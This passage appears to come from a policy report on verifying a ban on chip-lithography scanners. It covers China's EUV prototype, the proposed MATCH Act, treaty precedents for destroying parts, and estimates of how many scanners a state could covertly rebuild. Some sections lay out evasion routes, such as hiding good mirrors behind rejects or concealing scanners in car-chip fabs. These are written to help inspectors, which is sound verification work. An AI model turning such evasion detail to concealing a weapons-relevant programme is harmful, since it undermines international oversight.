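ASML needed two to four years to get from its demonstration scanners to the NXE:3100, the development scanner it introduced in 2010. If the Shenzhen prototype matches those demonstration scanners, the forecast's product method would give China a machine like the NXE:3100 between 2027 and 2029. Such a scanner prints finer lines in one exposure than immersion DUV does, so China would have a useful EUV scanner about ten years before commercial production and close to the government's 2028 target. The mirrors could easily delay this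 by several years, but parties that planned around commercial production in 2040 would still be using the wrong milestone.

With immersion DUV, China may already be able to assemble a few machines. The following rough calculation uses guesses for a mediocre scanner that exposes 100 wafers an hour and works half the time:

- Exposures a year: 100 × 8,760 × 0.5 = 438,000
- Finished wafers, at 80 exposures each: about 5,500
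- Working AI chips, if each wafer has room for 60 and a fifth of them work: about 66,000

Five such scanners would make about 330,000 chips a year. A chip factory also needs machines for etching, deposition and cleaning, which Chinese firms already sell in quantity.

### Export controls on components

Existing controls stop complete EUV scanners and many DUV models from reaching China, but they are weaker on components. According to The Economist, most of ASML's DUV exports to China, including parts and services, are not controlled.

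A bill before the US Congress, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would change that. It covers every immersion scanner regardless of performance, and components that China cannot yet make in high volume at the level of the market leader. It would stop sales to Chinese makers of chip equipment, so firms such as SMEE could not legally buy the foreign parts it covers. It would also ban servicing in advanced Chinese factories, including remote calibration, software updates and training.

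US allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their firms' products. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. By December its backers had attached it to the annual defence bill, and Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reported that Congress would vote in mid-December and would almost certainly pass it if it stayed attached. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip export bills for the defence package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten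 takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, was still appealing to Congress on 4 December. The bill was therefore not yet law on 5 December, and its final text may differ from the April version described here.

Even if it passes, the Act would be a poor substitute for controls under an agreement. It would expire after five years, and a new mirror maker would need at least four to get started, so the controls could lapse just as a secret programme needed more parts. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which could keep receiving parts legally, and someone could divert a few of those parts. The Act also would not address a secret programme in Germany, Japan or the United States.

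ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, because Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy ASML's scanners have to test domestic ones. It applies less to an agreement that also banned domestic production, because a secret scanner maker would have no commercial factories to test its machines in and would lack much of the feedback that ASML received from TSMC.

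### Ways to print without projection optics

Nanoimprint lithography needs no projection optics. The machine puts droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, then presses them with a transparent template that has the circuit pattern carved into its surface. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the machine then lifts the template off. Because no lens forms the image, the light's wavelength does not limit how fine the pattern can be. Canon has sold a machine of this kind since 2023 and gives its minimum line width as 14 nm.

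The template is harder to make than a reticle for a scanner. A reticle is four times as large as the pattern on the chip, but a template is the same size, so its lines must be as fine as the chip's. Pressing it into the resist also causes defects, because a trapped particle can spoil the pattern or damage the template. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is approximately

working share = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

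At 0.2 defects per cm², about 20 per cent of large AI chips with an area of 8 cm² work. At one defect per cm², only about one in 3,000 works. At that defect rate, 37 per cent of 1 cm² chips would still work, so a secret programme could make small chips and connect many of them, though the resulting system would be somewhat slower and use more power. Designers can also include spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

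Electron-beam writers, which make reticles and templates, can also draw directly on a wafer, but they are far too slow to replace a scanner. A modern writer takes about ten hours to make a reticle with a 137 cm² pattern. A wafer has about five times that area, and its finer pattern needs 16 times as many points per square centimetre, so one layer would take about 800 hours. A wafer with 20 fine layers would occupy the writer for nearly two years. A template, however, has no more points than a reticle, so it might take only ten hours.

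X-ray lithography is further from practical use. Researchers in the 1990s developed a version in which X-rays shine through a thin mask just above the wafer and cast a shadow of the pattern. The shadow blurs by roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap between mask and wafer. With a wavelength of 1 nm and a gap of 10 micrometres, the blur is about 100 nm. Reducing it to 20 nm would require holding a fragile mask 0.4 micrometres above the wafer without touching it. The American startup Substrate is trying to build a new X-ray system, which the AI Futures Project considers speculative.

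Destroying scanner optics would not affect any of these methods. Nanoimprint is the most serious gap because companies already sell nanoimprint machines, so an agreement would have to count and restrict them separately. Inspectors should also track electron-beam writers, since a nanoimprint programme needs one to make its templates.

### Supplier states and small states

China's experience is a bad guide to what Germany could do, because Zeiss already knows how to make the mirrors. If the parties left its factory intact, a German programme could finish a set of mirrors that was already in production and record it as scrap. The best protection would be to track every mirror blank through the factory, including the rejected ones.

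Japan and the United States fall between Germany and China. Nikon built experimental EUV scanners before it gave up on the technology, American laboratories did much of the early research, and engineers in both countries have built tin sources. No firm in either country makes full sets of modern EUV optics, but both countries would probably need less time than China has taken.

A small state may have neither factories nor engineers. The closest precedent is Pakistan, which built uranium centrifuges long before its industry could have designed them. The Economist recalls that its nuclear programme used blueprints A.Q. Khan stole from a Dutch laboratory in the 1970s. Pakistan bought many of the parts abroad. Scanners would be harder to copy this way, because even good machine shops, which can make many centrifuge parts, cannot make an EUV mirror. The state would also need a chip factory around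 the scanner and a steady supply of reticles and chemicals. A small state is more likely to matter as a hiding place. A larger state could store mirrors there or buy them through companies registered there, so an inventory limited to countries with chip factories would be incomplete.

### Traces of a secret programme

The Shenzhen project shows that secrecy can last for years. Huawei was recruiting ASML's engineers by 2020, but the first detailed public account of the prototype appeared only at the end of 2025. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. People talked to reporters despite the false names and guarded laboratory, and they might come forward sooner under an agreement that protected and rewarded informants.

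Specialists are probably the easiest trace to follow. Perhaps a few thousand people have worked on EUV optics, and many are named on papers or patents. If several optics specialists left their jobs within a year and stopped publishing, inspectors should ask where they went. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. However, privacy laws make such searches difficult. Reuters found that they limited ASML's ability to track its own former employees.

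Besides vacuum interferometers, an optics workshop would need a reflectometer to test its coatings with EUV light. A team without one might book time at a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces EUV light for many research groups. The operators' records would show who measured curved molybdenum-silicon mirrors and how large the mirrors were.

A working EUV scanner needs supplies that are hard to stockpile. Photoresist often deteriorates within a year, and EUV resist comes mainly from Japan. Two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all EUV reticle blanks. If lawful EUV production had ended, any new order for either product would be suspicious. Immersion scanners are harder to detect this way because their ArF resists also work in dry scanners, which may remain legal.

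Electricity use would reveal little, because an EUV scanner draws somewhat more than a megawatt, which is small compared with the demand of a large chip factory. The easiest place to hide a rebuilt immersion scanner may be a lawful factory that makes chips for cars. It already has the cleanroom, the etching machines and a reason to buy ArF resist, so satellite images and purchase records would look normal. Inspectors would have to go inside and check the lens of every scanner.

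## What earlier arms-control treaties chose to destroy

Arms-control negotiators have had to decide which parts of missiles, tanks and chemical plants to destroy, though nobody has written such rules for scanners. The INF Treaty (1987) abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. START (1991) and New START (2010) limited the two sides' long-range nuclear forces. The CFE Treaty (1990) limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans chemical weapons and the plants that make them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is also relevant, although its rules for centrifuge parts relied on monitoring instead of destruction.

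| Agreement | What the parties had to destroy | What the owner could keep |
|---|---|---|
| INF | Missile stages and front sections, launchers, canisters | Warhead devices, guidance elements |
| START | Silos, submarine launch tubes, bomber airframes, mobile missiles and their launchers | Warheads, guidance, bomber engines, missiles from silos |
| CFE | Tank hulls, turrets and guns; artillery; aircraft fuselages | Engines, aircraft wings, small machine guns |
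| Chemical Weapons Convention | All production equipment and buildings | Standard equipment, if the plant converts to peaceful use |
| Iran deal | No rotor tubes or bellows | Rotor tubes and bellows, under monitoring |

### Missiles without their warheads

Under the INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), the owner could remove a missile's nuclear warhead device and guidance elements before sending it for destruction. These were probably the hardest parts to make. The Reagan administration explained in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) why it spared them. It said destroying them would be "meaningless" unless the treaty also banned making new ones, and that such a ban would be extremely difficult to verify because warheads are small. The United States also wanted to keep the nuclear material.

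Negotiators chose the large parts, which inspectors could easily count and see destroyed. Crews burned or blew up missile stages and crushed the front sections. They cut launcher parts in two at places that were not assembly joints, so nobody could bolt the halves back together.

The INF Treaty required the United States to cut the chassis of its launchers in half. The Soviet SS-20 launcher lost only its launching equipment, the mountings and at least 0.78 metres of chassis behind the rear axle, presumably because the Soviet Union wanted to keep using the heavy trucks. START later used the same 0.78-metre cut for road-mobile launchers, but also barred owners from attaching anything that would lengthen the chassis again. A cut that leaves most of a machine intact needs a similar rule against replacing the part removed.

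Just before each destruction, inspectors recorded the type and number of items. They then watched the work and signed a report with the host country's representative. Before a crew burned a missile stage, an inspector checked that the stage carried no measuring instruments, because data from the burn could have helped missile designers.

Because the owner kept the warheads and guidance, the treaty also banned production and flight tests to stop it from making new missiles to carry them. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk could still make the longer-range SS-25 missile, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors monitored the factory gate continuously. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a former missile plant in Utah.

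The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the inventory had not covered every missile. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Soviet-supplied SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned.

The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal over Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The dispute was about a new missile that Russia had developed, and the end of the treaty did not bring back the old ones.

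### Silos, submarines and bombers

START's choice of parts depended partly on what satellites could see. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, the owner of a missile silo had to dig it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blast it to at least six. The hole then had to stay open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could see it. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* notes that the owner could keep the missile that had been in the silo.

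A missile on a truck or train can be hidden, so START had different rules for mobile missiles. The owner had to destroy both the missiles and the launchers it retired, with inspectors watching. Before the destruction began, the inspectors read each missile's unique identifier to check that the missile was one the owner had declared.

For a bomber, the owner could first remove the engines. Workers then cut off the tail, separated the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two, again away from assembly joints. The pieces stayed in the open for 90 days unless inspectors came sooner. The airframe of the American B-52 was the easiest part to see and probably also the hardest to replace, because Boeing had built the last B-52 in 1962. The engines could go to bombers that stayed in service.

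Submarines could also stay in service if the owner removed the whole missile section or cut out the launch tubes and the surrounding hull. The owner could then rebuild the submarine without those parts, but it had to look different from a missile submarine in satellite images.

New START's rules for removing weapons from the count were "far less demanding", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017), and gave both sides more freedom in how to reduce their forces. They also led to a dispute in 2018, when Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently disabled some submarine launch tubes and B-52s. The tubes and aircraft still existed, so Russia had to judge whether the changes to them were reversible. A scanner with its mirrors in place and a few components disabled would cause the same dispute.

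### Prescribed cuts to tanks and guns

The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) specifies the damage in more detail. A state that chose to destroy a tank by cutting had to remove the turret and any special equipment that operated the weapons, and then:

- weld the breech (the rear of the gun, where the shell goes in) shut in at least two places, or cut open the ring around it
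- cut through the gun tube no more than 100 mm from that ring
- cut off one of the pivots on which the gun tilts, with its mounting
- cut two sections from the rim of the opening where the turret sits, together at least a third of the circle
- cut out the parts of the hull where the drive to the tracks comes through.

The state could instead use explosives, crush the hull and turret until each was at least 20 per cent narrower, or drop a wrecking ball on them until the hull had cracked in three places and the turret in one. If it used either of the last two methods, it also had to disable the gun. Other states could send inspectors to watch, and the owner had no right to refuse them.

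The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the protocol describes the aim as removing a tank's firepower, mobility and armour. This differs from destroying whatever is hardest to replace. Countries with tank factories could make new hulls and guns, but any new tank would have counted towards the treaty's cap on the number each state could hold.

The negotiators did consider spare parts for artillery. Some guns have replaceable tubes, so an owner who destroyed only the tube could have mounted a spare on the surviving breech. The protocol therefore required the owner to destroy both.

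The rules also had to prevent fakes, so a state had to present the hull, turret and gun as one assembled tank. Otherwise, according to the American analysis, it could have collected parts from derelict tanks and claimed that they had been a working tank.

Several exemptions covered equipment that states were unwilling to lose. Aircraft wings were exempt because several states insisted on salvaging them. The Soviet Union was the main supporter of a rule that let states convert some tanks and armoured vehicles into bulldozers, cranes or fire engines. Each state could convert at most 750 tanks and had to disable them first.

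States could also keep two working examples of each type of weapon for museums. Two extra tanks make little military difference, but a similar exemption for scanners would be dangerous because two working EUV machines could print chips and give a secret workshop mirrors to copy.

### Specialised equipment in chemical plants

A chemical weapons plant contains many ordinary parts, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* divides the equipment into two groups. "Specialized equipment" includes the main production line, anything else that would touch the most dangerous chemicals, the machines that fill weapons, other equipment designed or installed specially for the plant, and "dedicated spares". "Standard equipment" is what the chemical industry generally uses, such as common production equipment and fire-fighting gear.

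If the owner closes the plant for good, it must destroy the buildings and all the equipment, both specialised and standard. If it wants to convert the plant to peaceful use, it can keep the standard equipment but must destroy all the specialised equipment and remove the special features of the buildings.

This definition comes closer to measuring how hard a part is to replace, since a state can buy standard equipment on the open market. But it also covers equipment made of corrosion-resistant alloys, which many industrial firms can supply. The negotiators were mainly identifying what made a plant suitable for chemical weapons.

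The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, sets out the rules in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. A state must start by listing each plant's buildings, specialised equipment and spare parts. It must also declare any production equipment it has transferred or received since 1946. Inspectors first visit 90 to 120 days after the convention takes effect for that state, to check the inventory and attach seals. They can return up to four times a year, normally with 48 hours' notice, and they witness the destruction and check every item against the list.

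Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can enter a converted weapons plant at any time for ten years after its conversion, look at all the equipment and take samples. The convention also requires states to destroy moulds and metal-forming dies specially designed to make the non-chemical parts of chemical munitions.

### Iran's rotor tubes and bellows

The Iran deal is the closest precedent for choosing the hardest part to replace. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a rotor, a thin-walled cylinder whose wall moves faster than sound. The rotor has to be light, strong and very well balanced. Some models join several rotor tubes with flexible metal connectors called bellows. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, uses four tubes, so 1,000 hidden tubes would supply at most 250 machines.

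The Iran nuclear deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231*, allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to monitor Iran's rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. Iran had to provide an inventory of all these parts, including those inside centrifuges, and report any changes. Inspectors could number and count them. Iran also had to declare the equipment used to make them and let the IAEA monitor it continuously. This equipment included flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin tubes; filament-winding machines, which wrap fibre into tubes; and the mandrels on which the tubes take shape.

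The supply of rotors limited how many centrifuges Iran could build, but Iran was unwilling to give them all up because it insisted on continuing to enrich uranium. The deal allowed enrichment within limits, so the negotiators chose to monitor the rotors instead of destroying them all.

The monitoring lasted about five years. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra inspection measures, and in June 2022 it removed the remaining IAEA cameras installed under the deal. The agency later reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stock of rotors and bellows and could not reconstruct the missing record.

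Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. By November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack.

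The technical choice seems to have been sound, and the monitoring failed because the political agreement behind it collapsed. But the consequences were worse than if Iran had destroyed its equipment before the collapse. Iran still had its rotors and the machines to make more, and each month without inspections increased the number it could have made without the IAEA's knowledge.

Iran did disable one important part under the deal, filling the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete so that the reactor could not produce plutonium as originally designed. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had secretly bought duplicates of the vessel's tubes. If he was right, inspectors saw the original part disabled while Iran held spares they did not know about. A state could likewise destroy a scanner's projection optics in front of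 inspectors while hiding a spare set.

### Rules that carry over to scanners

Most of these negotiators chose parts that were easy to see and that both sides could accept losing. They could do this because the treaties also banned or capped the complete weapons, and inspectors or satellites kept looking for new ones. A hidden missile or tank is also of limited use without an army that trains with it. But a few hidden scanners could make chips for years, so an agreement on scanners depends more on choosing a part that is hard to replace. Three rules from the earlier treaties still apply to scanners.

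1. If the parties destroy a part, they also have to control the production of new ones. The American argument about warheads applies directly to the projection optics, because destroying every set would gain little if Zeiss could go on making them without supervision.
2. The parties should treat spares and special tools as part of the machine. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for dedicated spares and some tools. The CFE Treaty dealt with spare gun tubes indirectly, by making owners destroy the breeches that the spares would have fitted. For EUV scanners, the tools include the chambers that measure the mirrors.
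3. Workers should break the part itself, away from any joint. A scanner is built to come apart into modules, so taking it apart achieves nothing. The equivalent of cutting a launcher between its joints is breaking the body of each mirror or lens.

### Where the comparison fails

Tanks and missiles belong to governments, which can order their armies to give them up. Most scanners belong to companies that use them to make ordinary products, and one EUV scanner can cost $400 million. The owners will want compensation, and both they and ASML will want to keep inspectors from learning trade secrets.

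Conversion to peaceful use is also harder to define for scanners than for tanks or chemical plants. A tank without its gun can be used as a bulldozer, and a sample from a chemical plant can reveal a banned substance. An EUV scanner prints phone processors and AI chips the same way, so no hardware change would allow one and prevent the other. The closest equivalent to conversion would be to salvage modules for use in scanners that remain legal, much as START let owners keep a bomber's engines.

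A mirror's quality is also invisible. INF inspectors could identify a missile by its size and shape, and anyone can see that a gun tube is in two pieces. But a good EUV mirror has a surface error of about 0.05 nm, and a reject with an error of 1 nm would look identical. A state could present the reject for destruction and hide the good mirror. The CFE Treaty's rule about complete assemblies would not prevent this, because the state could install the reject in a real scanner first. Satellites would not help either. Inspectors could easily see that a mirror was broken, but would find it hard to establish that it was genuine.

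EUV lithography also differs from these earlier cases because one company, Zeiss, makes nearly all the world's EUV projection optics. In the INF Treaty, both sides had missile factories and both accepted inspectors at a factory gate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states destroy production capacity in stages based on "levelling out", which reduces the differences between them. Restrictions on producing EUV optics would fall almost entirely on Germany, and no other state could make an equal concession of the same kind. Other states would have to give up something different, such as the scanners in their chip factories.

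An inventory of EUV optics is easier to check because the optics have only one maker. Under the INF Treaty, each side vouched only for its own data, and the other had to find any errors through inspections and intelligence. For EUV optics, inspectors could also compare the declared inventory with the delivery records of Zeiss and ASML.

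## Drawing up the list of parts to destroy, spares included

Once inspectors have an inventory, the parties must decide which of its modules to destroy. The table compares the main candidates. The replacement times are for a newcomer, a state whose firms do not yet make the module. A supplier state with running factories could replace any of these modules in months. D marks a documented entry, I an inference from indirect evidence and U an unknown.

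| Module | Time for a newcomer | Makers | Spares outside scanners | Working life | Secret sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV projection optics | At least 4 years (I) | Zeiss (D) | 0 to 20 low-NA sets in mid-2024 (I) | Many years (I) | Very hard (I) |
| EUV illuminator | Less than for the projection optics (I) | Zeiss (D) | U | U | Hard (I) |
| EUV stages | A few years (I) | ASML and its suppliers (D) | U | U | Hard for clamps and mirror blocks, easy for coils (I) |
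| EUV drive laser | U at full power | Trumpf, Mitsubishi Electric (D) | Few (I) | Years, with servicing (I) | Hard at full power, easier for a weak laser (I) |
| EUV collector | U | Zeiss, optiX fab (D) | About 140 in transit or repair (I) | 4 to 8 months (I) | Fairly easy (I) |
| Immersion lens | Many years (I) | Zeiss, Nikon (D); Chinese firms (U) | Some on the second-hand market (I) | Usually as long as the scanner (I) | Possible second-hand (I) |
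| Immersion stages | A few years (I) | ASML and its suppliers, Nikon (D) | Some on the second-hand market (D) | U | Fairly easy (I) |
| Excimer laser | Years at full power (I) | Cymer, Gigaphoton (D) | Hundreds of chambers (I) | About 6 months for a chamber (I) | Easy (I) |
| Frames, pumps, electronics | Months (I) | Many (I) | Many (I) | Varies (I) | Easy (I) |

Most of the unknowns concern stages and illuminators. ASML tracks how its spare parts are used and predicts when it will run out of each one, so it could probably supply much of the missing information. The parties should ask for those records before they settle on a list.

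### Four lists compared

The parties could destroy only the projection optics, or the optics and stages, or the optics, stages and light source, or the whole machine. To compare these lists, suppose a state retires 100 EUV scanners or 300 immersion scanners, then spends five years secretly rebuilding them while inspectors watch the known factories. The next table gives guesses at how many copies of each module the state could find or make in that time if the parties destroyed the originals. For the optics, the guesses cover only new production, and hidden sets are considered afterwards.

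| Module | EUV, no suppliers | EUV, supplier state | Immersion, no suppliers | Immersion, supplier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection optics (new production only) | 0–2 | 0–12 | 0–5 | 0–20 |
| Stages, complete sets | 6–25 | 13–60 | 16–70 | 50–120 |
| Light source | 8–28 | 17–60 | 35–140 | 100–220 |
| Scarcest part of the rest | 2–13 | 10–30 | 15–50 | 30–80 |

For example, the low guess for EUV stages in a state without suppliers is 2 hidden sets plus 2 a year from a workshop that takes three years to start up, which gives 2 + 2 × (5 − 3) = 6 sets after five years. The high guess is 10 hidden sets plus 5 a year after a two-year start-up, which gives 10 + 5 × (5 − 2) = 25. The last row is low for EUV because the illuminator also needs multilayer mirrors.

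No country makes every module of an EUV scanner, so "the EUV supplier state" here means Germany, the Netherlands and the United States acting together. Japan comes closest to making every module of an immersion scanner, since Nikon makes lenses and stages and Gigaphoton makes lasers.

As before, the scarcest module limits how many scanners can return. The two ends of each EUV range come from using the low guesses for all modules, then the high guesses for all modules.

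| State and hidden sets of optics | Optics only | Optics and stages | Optics, stages, light source | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppliers, 0 hidden | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| No suppliers, 5 hidden | 5–7 | 5–7 | 5–7 | 2–7 |
| No suppliers, 20 hidden | 20–22 | 6–22 | 6–22 | 2–13 |
| Supplier state, 0 hidden | 0–12 | 0–12 | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Supplier state, 5 hidden | 5–17 | 5–17 | 5–17 | 5–17 |
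| Supplier state, 20 hidden | 20–32 | 13–32 | 13–32 | 10–30 |

If the state has hidden no optics, all four lists give the same result. Five undeclared sets of optics raise the number for a state without suppliers from almost nothing to between 5 and 7, even if the stages or light sources are also destroyed.

The longer lists start to help when the hidden stock is larger. With 20 hidden sets and intact stages, a state without suppliers could restore at least 20 scanners. If the parties had destroyed the stages too, a badly prepared state could restore only 6, but a well-prepared one could still restore 22. A government that deliberately hid mirrors would probably hide stages too. A longer list therefore works best against leftover spares that nobody had planned to misuse. It also makes deliberate cheating riskier, because a complete set of modules takes up far more room than a set of mirrors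 and more people have to know about it.

Destroying the light source doesn't change any of the scanner counts in this table, but it can greatly reduce how many chips those scanners print. Using the earlier rough figures for weak light sources, five scanners would make about 2 million working AI chips a year with their original 250-watt sources and about 25,000 with 3-watt sources. This is a good reason to destroy the drive lasers, but doing so won't reduce output this way if the state has also hidden five of them.

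The illuminator may determine the whole-machine figures for EUV scanners, though this is a guess. If it does, adding it to the third list would give the parties nearly the same protection as scrapping everything.

The results for immersion scanners use larger hidden stocks, because more lenses exist.

| State and hidden lenses | Lens only | Lens and stages | Lens, stages, laser | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
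| No suppliers, 0 hidden | 0–5 | 0–5 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| No suppliers, 20 hidden | 20–25 | 16–25 | 16–25 | 15–25 |
| No suppliers, 80 hidden | 80–85 | 16–70 | 16–70 | 15–50 |
| Supplier state, 0 hidden | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| Supplier state, 20 hidden | 20–40 | 20–40 | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| Supplier state, 80 hidden | 80–100 | 50–100 | 50–100 | 30–80 |

Assuming eighty hidden lenses in one state is pessimistic but not absurd. About 5 per cent of the scanners ASML has sold over 30 years are no longer in use. If the same were true of 1,300 immersion scanners, about 65 lenses would be in idle or dismantled machines. The real number is probably lower, because immersion scanners are newer than much of what ASML has sold.

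China falls between the two kinds of state. If its scanner makers still depend on Zeiss lenses, it is close to a state without suppliers. But if a secret Chinese workshop could make 10 lenses a year after a one-year start-up, it would add 10 × (5 − 1) = 40 scanners in five years. Destroying the stages and lasers would hardly reduce that number, since Chinese firms can probably make the stages and replacement lasers are easy to buy.

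### An open rebuild by a supplier state

At ASML's 2026 output of about 65 low-NA scanners, replacing 300 of them would take 300 / 65 ≈ 4.6 years. Both numbers are already going out of date. ASML's list of June 2026 had 314 EUV scanners in operation, and deliveries in the second half of the year probably bring the fleet to around 350. If the rebuild began in January 2027 and lasted t years, with output at the planned 85 machines in the first year and 110 a year after that,

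85 + 110 × (t − 1) = 350
t ≈ 3.4 years

Chip production would recover sooner than that, because new scanners are faster. According to ASML, the NXE:3600D exposes 160 wafers an hour and the NXE:3800E up to 230. If the destroyed fleet averaged 160, then 350 × 160 / 230 ≈ 243 new scanners would match it, and making them would take about 2.4 years. According to the *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July that 30 per cent more scanners in 2027 would mean about 45 per cent more new wafer capacity, because ASML will have stopped making the slower model. According to the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a model exposing 260 wafers an hour will follow in 2027, at first in small quantities.

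Waiting would not make the problem much easier or harder. By the end of 2028 the fleet could reach 545 scanners, about five years' output at 110 a year. But output may well grow faster than planned. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026.

The immersion fleet would take longer to replace. ASML's annual report gives a count of about 1,000 machines in the NXT:1950 to NXT:1980 families, which leaves out the newest and oldest immersion models, so the earlier estimate of 1,300 may be too low. ASML expects to make about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, plans 30 per cent more for 2027 (about 170) and is studying a further 30 per cent for 2028 (about 220). At 220 a year, replacing 1,300 scanners would take roughly six years, and replacing the first 300 would take about a year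 and a half.

Recent experience suggests that Zeiss can raise its lens output quickly when the factory is running. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare to make far fewer immersion lenses than customers later wanted. Shipments were low in the first half of 2026, yet ASML expected the full-year total to match 2025's. A factory that had been idle for five years would take longer to raise output because some of its staff would have left.

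If a supplier state rebuilt openly, destroying whole scanners would slow it little more than destroying only the optics. If the parties destroyed only the optics, ASML could fit new ones to the old scanners. If they destroyed the whole machine, ASML would have to build new scanners, but James reports that ASML is cutting the build time from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. In both cases, Zeiss's output of optics would limit how many scanners ASML could finish each year. Destroying the rest of the machine would therefore delay the first scanners by a few months and later ones hardly at all, as long as ASML's factories still worked.

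What happens at Zeiss matters far more. A supplier state needs 350 sets of EUV optics, and the next table shows how many it would have after leaving an agreement that had lasted three years. The table assumes an output of 85 sets a year, six months to restart an idle factory and nine months to make a set. If the parties had destroyed the measuring equipment, it assumes the state would first need two years to set up new instruments, about as long as Zeiss took with its high-NA ones. These assumptions are all guesses.

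| What the parties did at the optics factory | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and production continued | 340 | 350 | 350 |
| Stopped production, left unfinished mirrors | 43 | 128 | 350 |
| Also destroyed unfinished mirrors | 0 | 64 | 319 |
| Also destroyed the measuring equipment | 0 | 0 | 191 |

If nobody had monitored the factory, Zeiss could have stored 255 sets of optics by the time the state left the agreement, and destroying the optics in the scanners would have achieved very little. Inspectors can prevent such a stockpile, but only destroying the unfinished mirrors and the equipment slows the factory down after the state expels the inspectors. In this example, the first new set would take nearly three years if the mirrors and equipment were destroyed.

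### Spares in depots and repair centres

According to a job advertisement for a warehouse manager from the recruitment firm Randstad, ASML has more than 50 local service warehouses, which are run by outside logistics companies and include cleanrooms for inspecting parts. An inspection limited to chip factories and ASML's own sites would miss all of them. Most of their stock is probably small parts that the list would not cover, but inspectors have to check because a warehouse equipped to handle clean parts could also store a wafer stage. The parties could require owners to move every listed module to a few sites, where inspectors would destroy it along with the scanners.

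Parts under repair are harder to trace because their owner may change. ASML names seven repair centres: Veldhoven in the Netherlands, Hwaseong in South Korea, Linkou in Taiwan, Beijing, and three in the United States (Wilton, San Diego, and Vancouver, Washington). The Beijing centre replaces an older one, according to DatacenterDynamics, so China has had repair stock and trained staff for some time. In 2025 ASML also started selling used parts back to six major suppliers, who repair them or take them apart for reuse. A supplier could therefore lawfully own a used stage module that appears in none of ASML's stock lists. Each supplier should declare the listed modules it holds, and worn or faulty modules should count the same as good ones because these firms can repair them.

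Even discontinued scanners can have large stocks of spare parts. When a supplier is about to stop making a part, ASML may place a "last time buy", a final order meant to cover future repairs. Inspectors should therefore check the final purchase orders for each listed module.

Different versions of a module also complicate the count. Dassen told investors that the NXE:3600D uses its own type of Zeiss optics, and that ASML expected to use up the last of them in 2026. So Zeiss does not supply one standard set for every low-NA scanner, though a newer set might still work in an older machine. Inspectors should therefore record the type of each set but count all types as possible spares. ASML also wants its low-NA and high-NA machines to share more parts and hopes for a common platform in the early 2030s, so the parties would have to revise any list as new models appeared.

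### Refurbished and half-built scanners

ASML has bought back old scanners since 1997, and its refurbished range now includes early immersion-generation platforms and the much older PAS 5500. It has resold more than 600 systems. According to Powers, it refurbishes and resells only about 30 in a typical year, 20 to 25 of them PAS machines, and does the work in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. ASML sold 17 used systems in the first half of 2026.

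The list should include scanners waiting for refurbishment as well as those in chip factories. Between signing and destruction, owners will want to sell their immersion scanners while they are still worth something. The parties should freeze all sales of immersion scanners and lenses on the day of signing. Otherwise the number of owners could grow while inspectors are still compiling the inventory. Sales of PAS machines could continue, because those scanners cannot print fine enough patterns for AI chips.

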